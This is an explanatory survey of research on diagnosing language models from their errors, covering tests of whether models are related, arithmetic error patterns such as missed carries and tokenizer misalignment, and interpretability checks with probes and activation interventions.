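Zhang and colleagues tested 770 model pairs, of which 98 were related. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while the best of four earlier methods detected 19.4%. Much of this advantage came from the format of the prompts. When every model received plain text without a chat format, one earlier method ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma overall, though Stemma still detected more related pairs at the 1% threshold.

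Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, many accusations can be wrong if few suspects are related to the source. If someone screens 1,000 models and ten are related, Stemma should flag about nine of the ten and also about ten unrelated models, so about half the accusations would be wrong. The 1% also comes from a particular set of open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the rate could be higher for other models. A developer who knows the method could alter its model's answers to this kind of question. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the only basis for an accusation.

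Kuditipudi and colleagues' test uses the order of the source model's training examples. A model retains text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The investigator measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the source's training examples, and checks whether later examples tend to have higher probabilities. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so its order is random. If the suspect model is independent of the source's training run, its probabilities can correlate with that order only by chance, even if both models trained on the same text. The test therefore doesn't need a set of unrelated models to estimate the false-positive rate.

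An investigator can calculate the probability of such luck exactly. They could shuffle the order 999 times and compare the correlations. If the real order gives a higher correlation than all the shuffled ones, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. In practice, a standard formula gives the p-value without shuffling. An investigator who accuses only when the p-value is below 0.001 will wrongly accuse, on average, one in every 1,000 independent models tested.

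Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Because the correlations were generally only between 0.001 and 0.1, the test needed about 100,000 tokens of training text for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The test also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model. The developers had listed it as trained on deduplicated data, but what it had memorized matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

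| Evidence | Access needed | Control of false positives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error agreement | Both models' answers | Comparison with many other pairs | 97% for two related Llama models, against an average of 60% |
| Stemma | Token probabilities from the source, written answers from the suspect | Threshold based on known unrelated pairs | 87.8% of related pairs detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
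| Memorisation order | The source's training text in order, token probabilities from the suspect or estimates of them | Exact, if the developer shuffled the text | p ≤ 10⁻⁸ for 35 of 41 derived models |

Few outsiders can run the memorisation test, because most developers keep their training text secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only the training order of some public documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so others could check its claim.

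Neither test identifies how two models came to be related. Stemma's benchmark counts a model as a relative if it was built from the source's parameters or trained on the source's outputs. A low p-value in the memorisation test shows that the suspect isn't independent of the source's training run, but a developer could also produce that result by training a new model on the same text in the same published order. To establish that one company copied another's parameters, an investigator would need further evidence, such as the suspect developer's training records or a comparison of the two models' parameters.

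## Inferring a method of calculation from errors in addition

Shared mistakes can show that two models are related, but not how either model arrives at an answer. To infer a model's method, an investigator needs a task on which different methods produce different errors. Addition is the best-studied example. Anyone can check the answers and make up new problems. For each wrong digit, an investigator can also work out which digit a particular faulty method would have produced, as Brown and Burton did with pupils' subtraction.

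Language models also have a difficulty that pupils don't. People add from right to left, so they know about each carry before they need it. A model that gives only the answer writes it from left to right. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, it must already have accounted for a carry that starts in the units column and passes through the tens. Much of the research on these errors is about how models predict carries and why the predictions fail.

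### Numbers cut in the wrong place

The tokenizer can cause trouble even when the carries are easy. The one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cuts a number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, which the tokenizer cuts like this:

| Number | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 8302080 | 830, 208, 0 |
| 3529456 | 352, 945, 6 |
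| 11831536 | 118, 315, 36 |

The answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its groups don't line up with theirs. The answer's fourth digit is in its second group, but it depends on the third digits of the two numbers, which are in their first groups.

Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, after eight worked examples. When the answer was as long as the longer of the two numbers, the model got 844 of 900 problems right. When the answer was longer than both numbers, it got 8.25% right. Nearly all the wrong answers in this second group had the correct first three digits and a wrong fourth digit.

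Writing the numbers with commas tests whether the tokenizer's cuts cause the errors. The tokenizer then has to cut 8,302,080 into 8, 302 and 080, so the groups line up from the right. On a mixed set of problems, commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. Spaces or # signs in the same places worked about as well, so the gain probably didn't come from commas being common in written numbers. Separators every three digits from the left didn't help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus sign, which suggests that the gain didn't come from extra tokens allowing more computation.

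This is strong evidence that the cuts caused the errors, because the controls changed little else, but it is weaker evidence about the model's method. A pupil with a definite bug writes a predictable wrong digit, whereas GPT-3.5's fourth digit could be off by almost any amount, though errors of one were slightly more common. Singh and Strouse take the regularity as a sign of some underlying algorithm, but only the position of the error was regular, so the pattern doesn't show which algorithm it might be.

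With commas, the model still missed 25 of 1,300 problems. In 24 of them it was off by one, nearly always in the last digit of a token. The model writes all the digits within a token at once, but the last digit needs a carry from the next token, which it hasn't written yet.

### Answers that are wrong in one digit

A model might store 833 as a quantity, like a position on a number line, or as an 8, a 3 and a 3. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) used errors to choose between these possibilities. If models stored quantities imprecisely, their wrong answers to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 should be close in value to the correct sum, 833, such as 831 or 834. Levy and Geva report that models are more likely to write 633 or 823, which differ from 833 in one digit.

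Meta's Llama 3 8B attempted 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. It was also asked which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in a single digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared quantities should have made the fewest errors when the hundreds differed, because those numbers are furthest apart.

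Levy and Geva concluded that the model represents each digit separately. The tokenizer can't be the reason, since Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999. But some of the errors could come from the addition rather than from how the model stores numbers. For example, carrying 1 instead of 2 from the units column would give 823, which is wrong in only one digit. The comparison task involves no carrying, so it is better evidence.

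Levy and Geva then used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from the model's activations. Probes for the separate decimal digits recovered the whole number about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, while probes for the number as a single quantity succeeded less than 1% of the time. When Levy and Geva altered the activations to change one digit by five, such as turning 375 into 325, the model wrote exactly the intended number in only 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. The probes therefore found the digit-by-digit representation that the errors had suggested, but the model may also store numbers in other ways.

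### Shifted numbers and close carries

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google classified the errors that leading models made on much longer sums. They asked each model to add two random numbers of the same length and write just the answer, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version still sometimes failed to use code or miscopied the result.

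Most of the errors fitted one of two descriptions. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted left or right. For example, the correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins 567900 counts as a misalignment. Bie and colleagues allowed shifts of up to ten places in either direction and required the first six digits to match. At most 20 of the roughly one million possible six-digit beginnings would match, so a random answer would count as a misalignment about 0.002% of the time.

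In a close-carry error, the model gets a carry wrong in a column that adds up to 10, just enough to carry, or 9, just too little. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add up to 10, so an answer in the twenties indicates a missed carry. In 10 + 19 = 29, they add up to 9, so an answer in the thirties indicates an extra carry. Only the first wrong digit counts, because later mistakes may follow from it.

Bie and colleagues give no chance rate for close-carry errors, but their figures allow a rough estimate. About 20% of columns add up to 9 or 10, and next to such a column only one of the nine possible wrong digits would count as a close-carry error. Random wrong digits would therefore match about 2% of the time. This test is much looser than the one for misalignment, but chance can still explain at most a small part of the matches in the table.

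| Model | Errors that fit either description | Digits per token | Most common misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 | Shifts in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Over a third of GPT-5's errors were of neither kind. Some models also wrote answers far longer than the correct one, occasionally thousands of digits long.

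These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, note that commercial models have improved at arithmetic and often use a tool for large calculations. The same classification should still be useful for any model that makes mistakes when adding without tools.

### Lengths divisible by three

GPT-5's tokenizer splits numbers from the left into groups of three digits, so a 30-digit number becomes ten full tokens, while a 31-digit number has a single digit left over at the end. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token.

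Bie and colleagues found that misalignment errors also rose and fell every three digits in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in Gemini or Gemma. Inferring from these errors that Claude's tokens hold three digits, and then using the tokens to explain the errors, would be circular, so they checked with Anthropic's token-counting service, which reports how many tokens a text contains. For Claude, the count rose by one for every three digits, rounded up, as it does for GPT-5. For Gemini, Google's service showed that the count rose by one for every digit.

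The table of shifts also fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misaligned the numbers by three places, and the single-digit models by one, so the most common misalignment in each case was one token.

However, tokens of uneven length can't be the main cause of misalignment, because the single-digit models misaligned numbers more often overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep its place, and that a shorter one at the end takes away some of the benefit. GPT-5 also doesn't seem to have the fault that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5, which appeared when the answer was longer than both numbers. This happens about equally often at every length, so the fault wouldn't produce a pattern that repeats every three digits.

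### Slips that occur independently

Models miss some close carries and get others right. Bie and colleagues propose that this works like a series of coin flips. At each close carry, the model has the same probability *p* of making a mistake, whatever happened at the others. A sum with *n* close carries then comes out right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* were 2%, a sum with 15 close carries would be correct 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 74% of the time. Sums of numbers with about 75 digits typically have that many close carries.

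To test the idea, they selected problems with exactly 15 close carries and left out answers with other kinds of error. For each model, they chose the *p* that matched its overall error rate, then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. The results were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. But several models made fewer mistakes at the last close carry than the formula predicts, which fits their generally better accuracy on the final digits.

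A good fit here suggests that one close carry has little effect on the next, but some close carries could still be harder than others, depending on their digits. If hard and easy ones were mixed at random through the sums, the number of correct carries before the first mistake would follow the same curve, with *p* as the average error rate.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a theory of that kind. They suppose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then cuts it down to a whole number. For any digit of the answer, the carry value is

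Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

where *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry value for the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1.

The model's estimate is slightly off, because random noise with a standard deviation of σ shifts it up or down. With a carry value of 1.51, a small shift makes no difference. With 1.98, a small upward shift takes the estimate past 2, and the digit comes out one too high. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of an error is

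P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term covers estimates that fall below the correct whole number, and the second covers those that reach the next one. Errors should therefore be common when the carry value is near a whole number and rare in between.

Wen and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so that no error could result from an earlier one. At the digit position they studied most closely, 93% of the errors were off by one. The error rate peaked near whole-number carry values, and the formula accounted for 80% of its variation (R² = 0.80), with noise of about 0.05.

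The same shape appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with a somewhat looser fit. The noise rose to 0.12 in sums of four numbers and to 0.25 in sums of five. The formula works less well for the first and last digits of an answer. All three models use a separate token for each digit, so the results may not apply to models with three-digit tokens.

Two experiments inside Qwen3-4B support the theory to some extent. In the first, Wen and colleagues recalculated each digit from the column sum and the carry that probes read in the activations. The recalculated digit was right 86.7% of the time. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry seems to be the main source of error. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) also found traces of the right digit in another small model when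 it wrote a wrong one, though they caution that the probes may be refining partial information.

The other experiment is a steering test, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction. It used columns whose own digits add up to a number ending in 3, so a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. Wen and colleagues averaged the activations for correct 4s and for correct 5s, then pushed individual cases along the line between the two averages. A wrong 5 with a carry value of 1.96 became a 4 after a push of about 0.1, and a wrong 4 with a carry value of 2.00 became a 5 after a push of about 0.3. Correct digits with carry values of 1.62 and 2.36 needed pushes of about 0.5 to change.

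As the theory predicts, digits near the boundary were easier to change. But the push acted just before the model chose its digit, in the direction from typical 4s to typical 5s, so it would probably turn a 4 into a 5 whatever method the model had used. Smaller pushes may have been enough near a whole number only because the model was less sure of those digits. The published thresholds also come from four examples in one group of sums.

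### Telling a coin flip from a noisy carry

A carry is close if its carry value is at least 0.90 and less than 1.10. Under the coin-flip model, the error rate is the same throughout this range, but under the noisy-carry model it depends on how close the value is to 1. Comparing error rates on problems within the range would therefore distinguish the two models.

Consider the hundreds digit in two problems. In 240 + 350 = 590 the carry value is 0.90, and in 245 + 354 = 599 it is 0.99. With noise of 0.05, the formula of Wen and colleagues gives

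carry value 0.90: Q(0.10/0.05) = Q(2) ≈ 2% errors
carry value 0.99: Q(0.01/0.05) = Q(0.2) ≈ 42% errors

The other term in the formula is negligible here. These rates come from the formula, not from measurements in either paper. The tens column adds up to 9 in both problems, so under the coin-flip model both have the same error rate, *p*.

With differences this large, 50 problems of each kind should be enough. The noisy-carry model predicts about one error in the first set and 21 in the second, while the coin-flip model predicts roughly equal numbers. Bie and colleagues could also run the test on the answers they already collected by sorting the close carries according to the digits further to the right.

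The peaks that Wen and colleagues found near whole numbers are not quite conclusive for Qwen3-4B. A constant error rate within 0.1 of each whole number, with almost no errors elsewhere, would also produce peaks, but with flat tops. Wen and colleagues don't report comparing their curve with a flat-topped one. The two groups also studied different models, and a large commercial model may not fail in the same way as a small open one.

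### Looking one column ahead

A model might also predict each carry by adding only the digits in the next column to the right, as *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) suggests. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that doesn't look that far has to guess.

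Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with five sets of 100 problems. The models did well on three sets but had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9, as in 246 + 155 = 401 and 256 + 142 = 398. Llama-3-8B writes three digits per token, so the researchers gave it six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens. It made the same kind of mistake at the boundary between the tokens.

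Probes gave similar evidence. While Mistral and Gemma were generating the hundreds digit of the answer, probes recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time, but the tens digit notably more often.

A noisy carry would also produce all of this. The carry values in the two difficult examples are 1.01 and 0.98, while those in the examples from the easy sets are 0.55, 0.61 and 1.15. A noisy estimate would also hide the units digit, because noise of 0.05 is five times the 0.01 that each unit adds to the carry value.

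Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with this one-column rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. They consider this almost exactly what they measured. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. But the calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, when ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9 and only one adds up to 0. With random digits, the sum is 9 in 10% of problems, and the model has to guess. It will get half of those wrong, so the rule predicts 95%.

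Three of the four measured accuracies are higher than that. Those models probably use some information from the units column, so a strict one-column rule is too simple. The noisy-carry formula with noise of 0.05 predicts about 96%, although Wen and colleagues estimated that noise from different models and longer sums.

The one-column rule becomes less accurate as more numbers are added, because larger carries are possible. With four numbers, the units column can carry up to 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the tens column could total anything from 28 to 31, and the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. Baeumel and colleagues found that the rule predicted the decline in first-digit accuracy well, but that models did worse than predicted on sums of eight to eleven numbers. They suspect that models see few such sums in training. The growth in noise that Wen and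 colleagues measured is another possible explanation.

The next table compares the three theories on individual problems. The percentages are expected error rates in the hundreds digit, again calculated, not measured, with noise of 0.05. For the coin flip, *p* is 20%, about the average error rate of the noisy-carry model over all close carries.

| Problem | Sum of the tens digits | Carry value | Coin flip | Noisy carry | One-column rule |
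|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 324 = 555 | 5 | 0.55 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 240 + 350 = 590 | 9 | 0.90 | 20% | 2% | 50% |
| 245 + 354 = 599 | 9 | 0.99 | 20% | 42% | 50% |
| 249 + 349 = 598 | 8 | 0.98 | 20% | 34% | 0% |
| 250 + 352 = 602 | 10 | 1.02 | 20% | 34% | 0% |
| 199 + 199 = 398 | 18 | 1.98 | 0% | 34% | 0% |

The fourth and fifth problems are particularly useful because the one-column rule gives the right carry for both. Tens digits that add up to 8 never produce a carry, and tens digits that add up to 10 always do. The last problem is less decisive because, although the noisy-carry formula allows a carry of 2, a model could have learned that adding two numbers never produces a carry of more than 1.

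### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found evidence that Llama 3 8B combines many small rules, each in a single neuron. The theories so far assume instead that a model has one method, which sometimes fails. On 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron in Llama responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer, but together they can make 158 the most likely token.

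Of the neurons that mattered most for each of the four basic operations, 91% could be assigned to a rule of some kind. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy would make sense if several other rules also support each answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly lower. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its rules don't favour the right number strongly enough, though both the difference and the sample were small.

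If a model adds by applying several rules, its wrong answers should still obey some of them. For instance, a wrong answer might be in the right range, or it might be even if the correct answer is even. Close carries would not be especially important unless some of the rules depended on them.

The evidence for partial rules comes from problems whose numbers and answers each fit into one token, so the model never had to carry between tokens. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with single-digit tokens may work differently. A model could also use both partial rules and carry estimates, with the rules supplying the digits inside each token and the estimates handling carries between tokens.

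### Errors in multiplication

Bolton and colleagues tested whether the noisy-carry theory also explains multiplication. They gave five small open models 16,991 problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits. Long multiplication also involves columns and carries, so they calculated a carry value for each digit and fitted the formula to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit numbers. The fit was worse than a horizontal line (R² = −1.74).

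The theory's failure on multiplication doesn't count heavily against it as an account of addition. In the sums of three numbers, the carry value was always below 3, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17. Noise grew quickly as Wen and colleagues added more numbers to the sums, and in multiplication it could be large enough to hide any peaks. But the failure means the formula isn't a general description of how these models do arithmetic.

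The errors had a different pattern. Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). Four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity, so random errors would preserve parity 44.4% of the time. A carry that was off by one would always change the parity. The pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma.

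| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

A preference for even digits could produce a similar result, and it partly explains the result in the units column. Products are usually even and the model produces even units digits more often than odd ones, so guesses with that bias would preserve parity 79.1% of the time, compared with the observed 89.8%. In the tens column, guesses with the model's bias would preserve parity only about 44% of the time, so the bias can't explain the observed 92.7%.

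Llama and Gemma may lack the pattern because they get so few answers right that many of their errors are close to guesses. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-0.8B was more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B and preserved parity less often. In the two highest columns, Qwen3.5-2B's errors were mostly off by one, which suggests mistakes in carrying there, but only the largest problems have digits in those columns.

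Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. Partial rules like those Nikankin and colleagues found could have this effect if a rule for parity worked while the others failed. But a carry that was off by two would also preserve parity, and Bolton and colleagues counted every wrong digit, including those that came after an earlier mistake. They haven't yet examined the model's activations, but they propose to take pairs of problems whose answers differ in parity and replace activations from one problem with those from the other. If the model tracks parity separately, some of these replacements should change a digit from odd to even.

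## Checking the inferred mechanism inside the model

Anyone who can download a model can test a suspected mechanism by changing the model's activations, as Bolton and colleagues propose to do for parity. The table gives the usual steps for an imaginary model that answers 8 for every list of eight or more words. The suspected mechanism is that the model stops counting at eight.

| Step | In this example | What the step adds |
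|---|---|---|
| Turn the explanation into a prediction about activations | The activations should distinguish six words from seven, but not ten from eleven | The explanation can now turn out to be wrong |
| Read the activations with a probe | Train a probe to read the number of words so far | Whether the information is there |
| Intervene | Copy the activations that carry the count from a six-word list into a ten-word list, which should change the answer to 6 | Whether the model uses the information |
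| Make a random change of the same size | Alter the activations equally strongly in an arbitrary direction | Whether any disturbance would have had the same effect |
| Predict errors on new inputs | The answer should be 8 for untried words and lengths | Whether the explanation holds beyond the cases that suggested it |

### Why a successful probe isn't enough

If a probe succeeds, the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for caution. The probe may be reading something else that varies with the quantity. Later parts of the model may not use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. And a complicated probe may compute the quantity itself. One check for this third problem is to assign random labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe to predict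 them. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success comes from the probe's flexibility.

To find out whether the model uses the information, an investigator has to change it. One way is to erase it. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the direction along which a simple probe reads the quantity, the erased version is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*

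For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), then *h*′ = (0, 4), which removes the part the probe reads and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model now does worse at the task, it was probably using the information. If it does just as well, it may have a second copy elsewhere. Another test is to swap in the corresponding part of the activations from a different input. Erasing tests whether the model needs the information, and swapping tests whether changing it is enough to change the answer. Unlike removing training data, neither requires retraining.

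The comparison with a random change matters because activations are lists of thousands of numbers, and a large change in almost any direction will alter some answers. Suppose a change along the probe's direction corrects 20 of 100 errors. That is good evidence if a random change of the same size corrects two, but nearly worthless if it corrects 18. Even a change that corrects more errors than the random one may work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, which was a weakness of Wen and colleagues' steering test on carries.

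### Counting ten apples

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Each "apple" was a single token, so tokenization did not obscure the items.

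Of the three models that seem unable to count to ten, at least one can. Llama-3.2-3B gave the right answer when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words.

Venkatesh trained probes to predict the count in lists of 3 to 15 repeated words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes accounted for over 99% of the variation in the count at every layer after the initial embeddings. In the other two failing models, the figure was about 95–98% at the layers where the wrong answer emerged. Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly and that a late component overwrites it.

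The probes don't quite establish the first half of this. In these lists, more apples always meant a longer prompt, so a probe that detected only length would have done equally well. A list of nine apples and one banana distinguishes the number of apples from the length, which is ten words. All five models miscounted the apples in this list when spaces separated the words, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, as it would if it relied on length.

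The evidence about the late component comes from tracking the answer through the model's layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The logit lens converts the activations at any point into token scores, as if the model ended there. In Llama-3.2-1B, the highest-scoring number was 12 before the feed-forward block of layer 14 and 8 after it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the feed-forward block of layer 26 changed it from 10 to 14.

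Venkatesh then disabled these blocks, setting the block's output to zero in the 1B model. The table's last column shows the results of a gentler intervention in the 3B model, which replaced the block's output with its average over lists of different words.

| Correct count | Llama-3.2-1B, intact | Llama-3.2-1B, block set to zero | Llama-3.2-3B, block set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
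| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

The intervention corrected none of the 1B model's wrong answers and made its one right answer wrong. The 3B model came closer to the correct counts but still missed ten. Both blocks clearly affect the answer, but Venkatesh doesn't report the effect of disabling other blocks, so it is hard to say how much these two differ from the rest.

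The number that the block overwrites isn't always correct either. In the 1B model, the logit lens gave 12 before the block for every list length tested from 8 to 15. In the 3B model, it gave 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12. So even if the activations contain the correct count in a form a probe can read, the models hadn't yet turned it into the number they were about to write. It would be wrong to conclude that Llama-3.2-3B can't count, but one block overwriting a correct answer doesn't fully explain its errors.

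### Unbalanced parentheses

Computer code provides a clearer case of a wrong signal outweighing a correct one. A line that begins `print(str(str(123` needs three closing parentheses, and language models sometimes write too many or too few. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied this error in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The tokenizers have a separate token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so the model has to output the right one of four tokens. Every model got every case right when the line needed one or two parentheses, but all four GPT-2 models scored 0% when it needed four.

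Rai and colleagues looked at attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. Each head adds something to the score of every token, so they could check which of the four tokens would score highest based on one head alone. A head that always scores four parentheses highest gets every four-parenthesis line right and all the others wrong, so they looked for heads that were at least 70% accurate on two or more of the four kinds of line. CodeLlama-7b had seven among its 1,024 heads. One of these was right nearly every time on all four kinds, which is better than the whole model's average of 96%.

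One explanation is that errors occur when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. Suppose a reliable attention head adds 2 points to the right token's score, while several unreliable heads together add 3 to a wrong token's score. The model picks the wrong token. Doubling the reliable head's output would give the right token 4 points, and the model would pick it instead.

The intervention multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a factor of 1.1 to 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on lines that needed three or four parentheses. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on every kind of line, except GPT-2 Small on lines that needed four. Rai and colleagues couldn't explain the exception.

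They compared their method of choosing heads with another, which measures how much the answer changes when a head's activations are replaced with those from a different prompt. They report no comparison with random heads. In the models with over a billion parameters, the other method worked about as well, although it often chose different heads. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two sets of four heads, with none in common, raised accuracy to about 100%. This suggests that the model has several usable mechanisms, but it doesn't show how many other sets would have worked. Strengthening a head doesn't always help, though. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five of the other method's heads to the ten best cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

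The test of new inputs was weak, because the test lines differed from the training lines only in the three-digit number. But Rai and colleagues also checked for damage elsewhere. On a general programming test, strengthening 20 heads raised Llama 2's score from 11.58% to 17.07% and changed CodeLlama's and Pythia's by less than a point. Strengthening a new set of heads selected for arithmetic raised Pythia's accuracy at multiplication from 14% to 35%, but left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition and subtraction, presumably because it had no heads reliable enough to strengthen.

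### Two routes to a false fact

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), by Lei Yu, Meng Cao and colleagues, traced false statements of fact through Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-J and found two kinds of failure. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In one kind of failure, the early layers don't supply enough information about Australia, so "Canberra" never becomes a likely answer. In the other, the information is there, but attention heads in the later layers select the wrong city.

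Both cases produce the same output but need different remedies. Strengthening the heads that select an answer can help only if the model has stored the right one. An investigator without access to the activations can get some evidence by rewording the question, since a model that answers "Canberra" to another wording must have stored the fact. If no wording works, the fact may be missing or stored in a way that none of the questions reached.

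Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) adds an explanation of why a model guesses when it could decline to answer. The researchers used a second network to separate Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable subject. They found that features for declining to answer are active by default and that features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it didn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

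This could explain some false answers about real people. For example, the model credited the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper he didn't write. According to Anthropic, his name was familiar enough to suppress "I don't know", although the model couldn't recall a paper of his. So either recalling one of his papers or declining to answer would have prevented the error.

The Batkin intervention is good evidence that these features can switch the model between declining and guessing, but weaker evidence about how often this happens without intervention. The researchers traced the computation in a simplified replacement for the model, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

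### Bible verses and 9.11

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released an interface that shows which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are active as it answers. Its best-known example was the model's claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The active neurons included groups associated with Bible verses and dates. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9, and 11 September comes after 9 September, so the model might have been ordering the numbers as verses or dates. When Transluce suppressed these neurons, the model gave the right answer.

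One corrected answer is weak evidence for this explanation. The question has only two possible answers, so a disturbance that left the model guessing would produce the right one half the time. To rule out guessing, an investigator would test many pairs of numbers and compare the results with those from suppressing an equal number of other active neurons. They would also test pairs such as 9.5 and 9.8, whose order is the same for verses, dates and decimals. If suppressing the Bible neurons corrects a specific confusion, the model should still get those pairs right.

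The labels are also uncertain. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained a language model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that, on automated measures, its descriptions are about as good as a human expert's. But a neuron labeled "Bible verses" might respond to any two numbers separated by punctuation, including software versions, where 9.11 also comes after 9.9.

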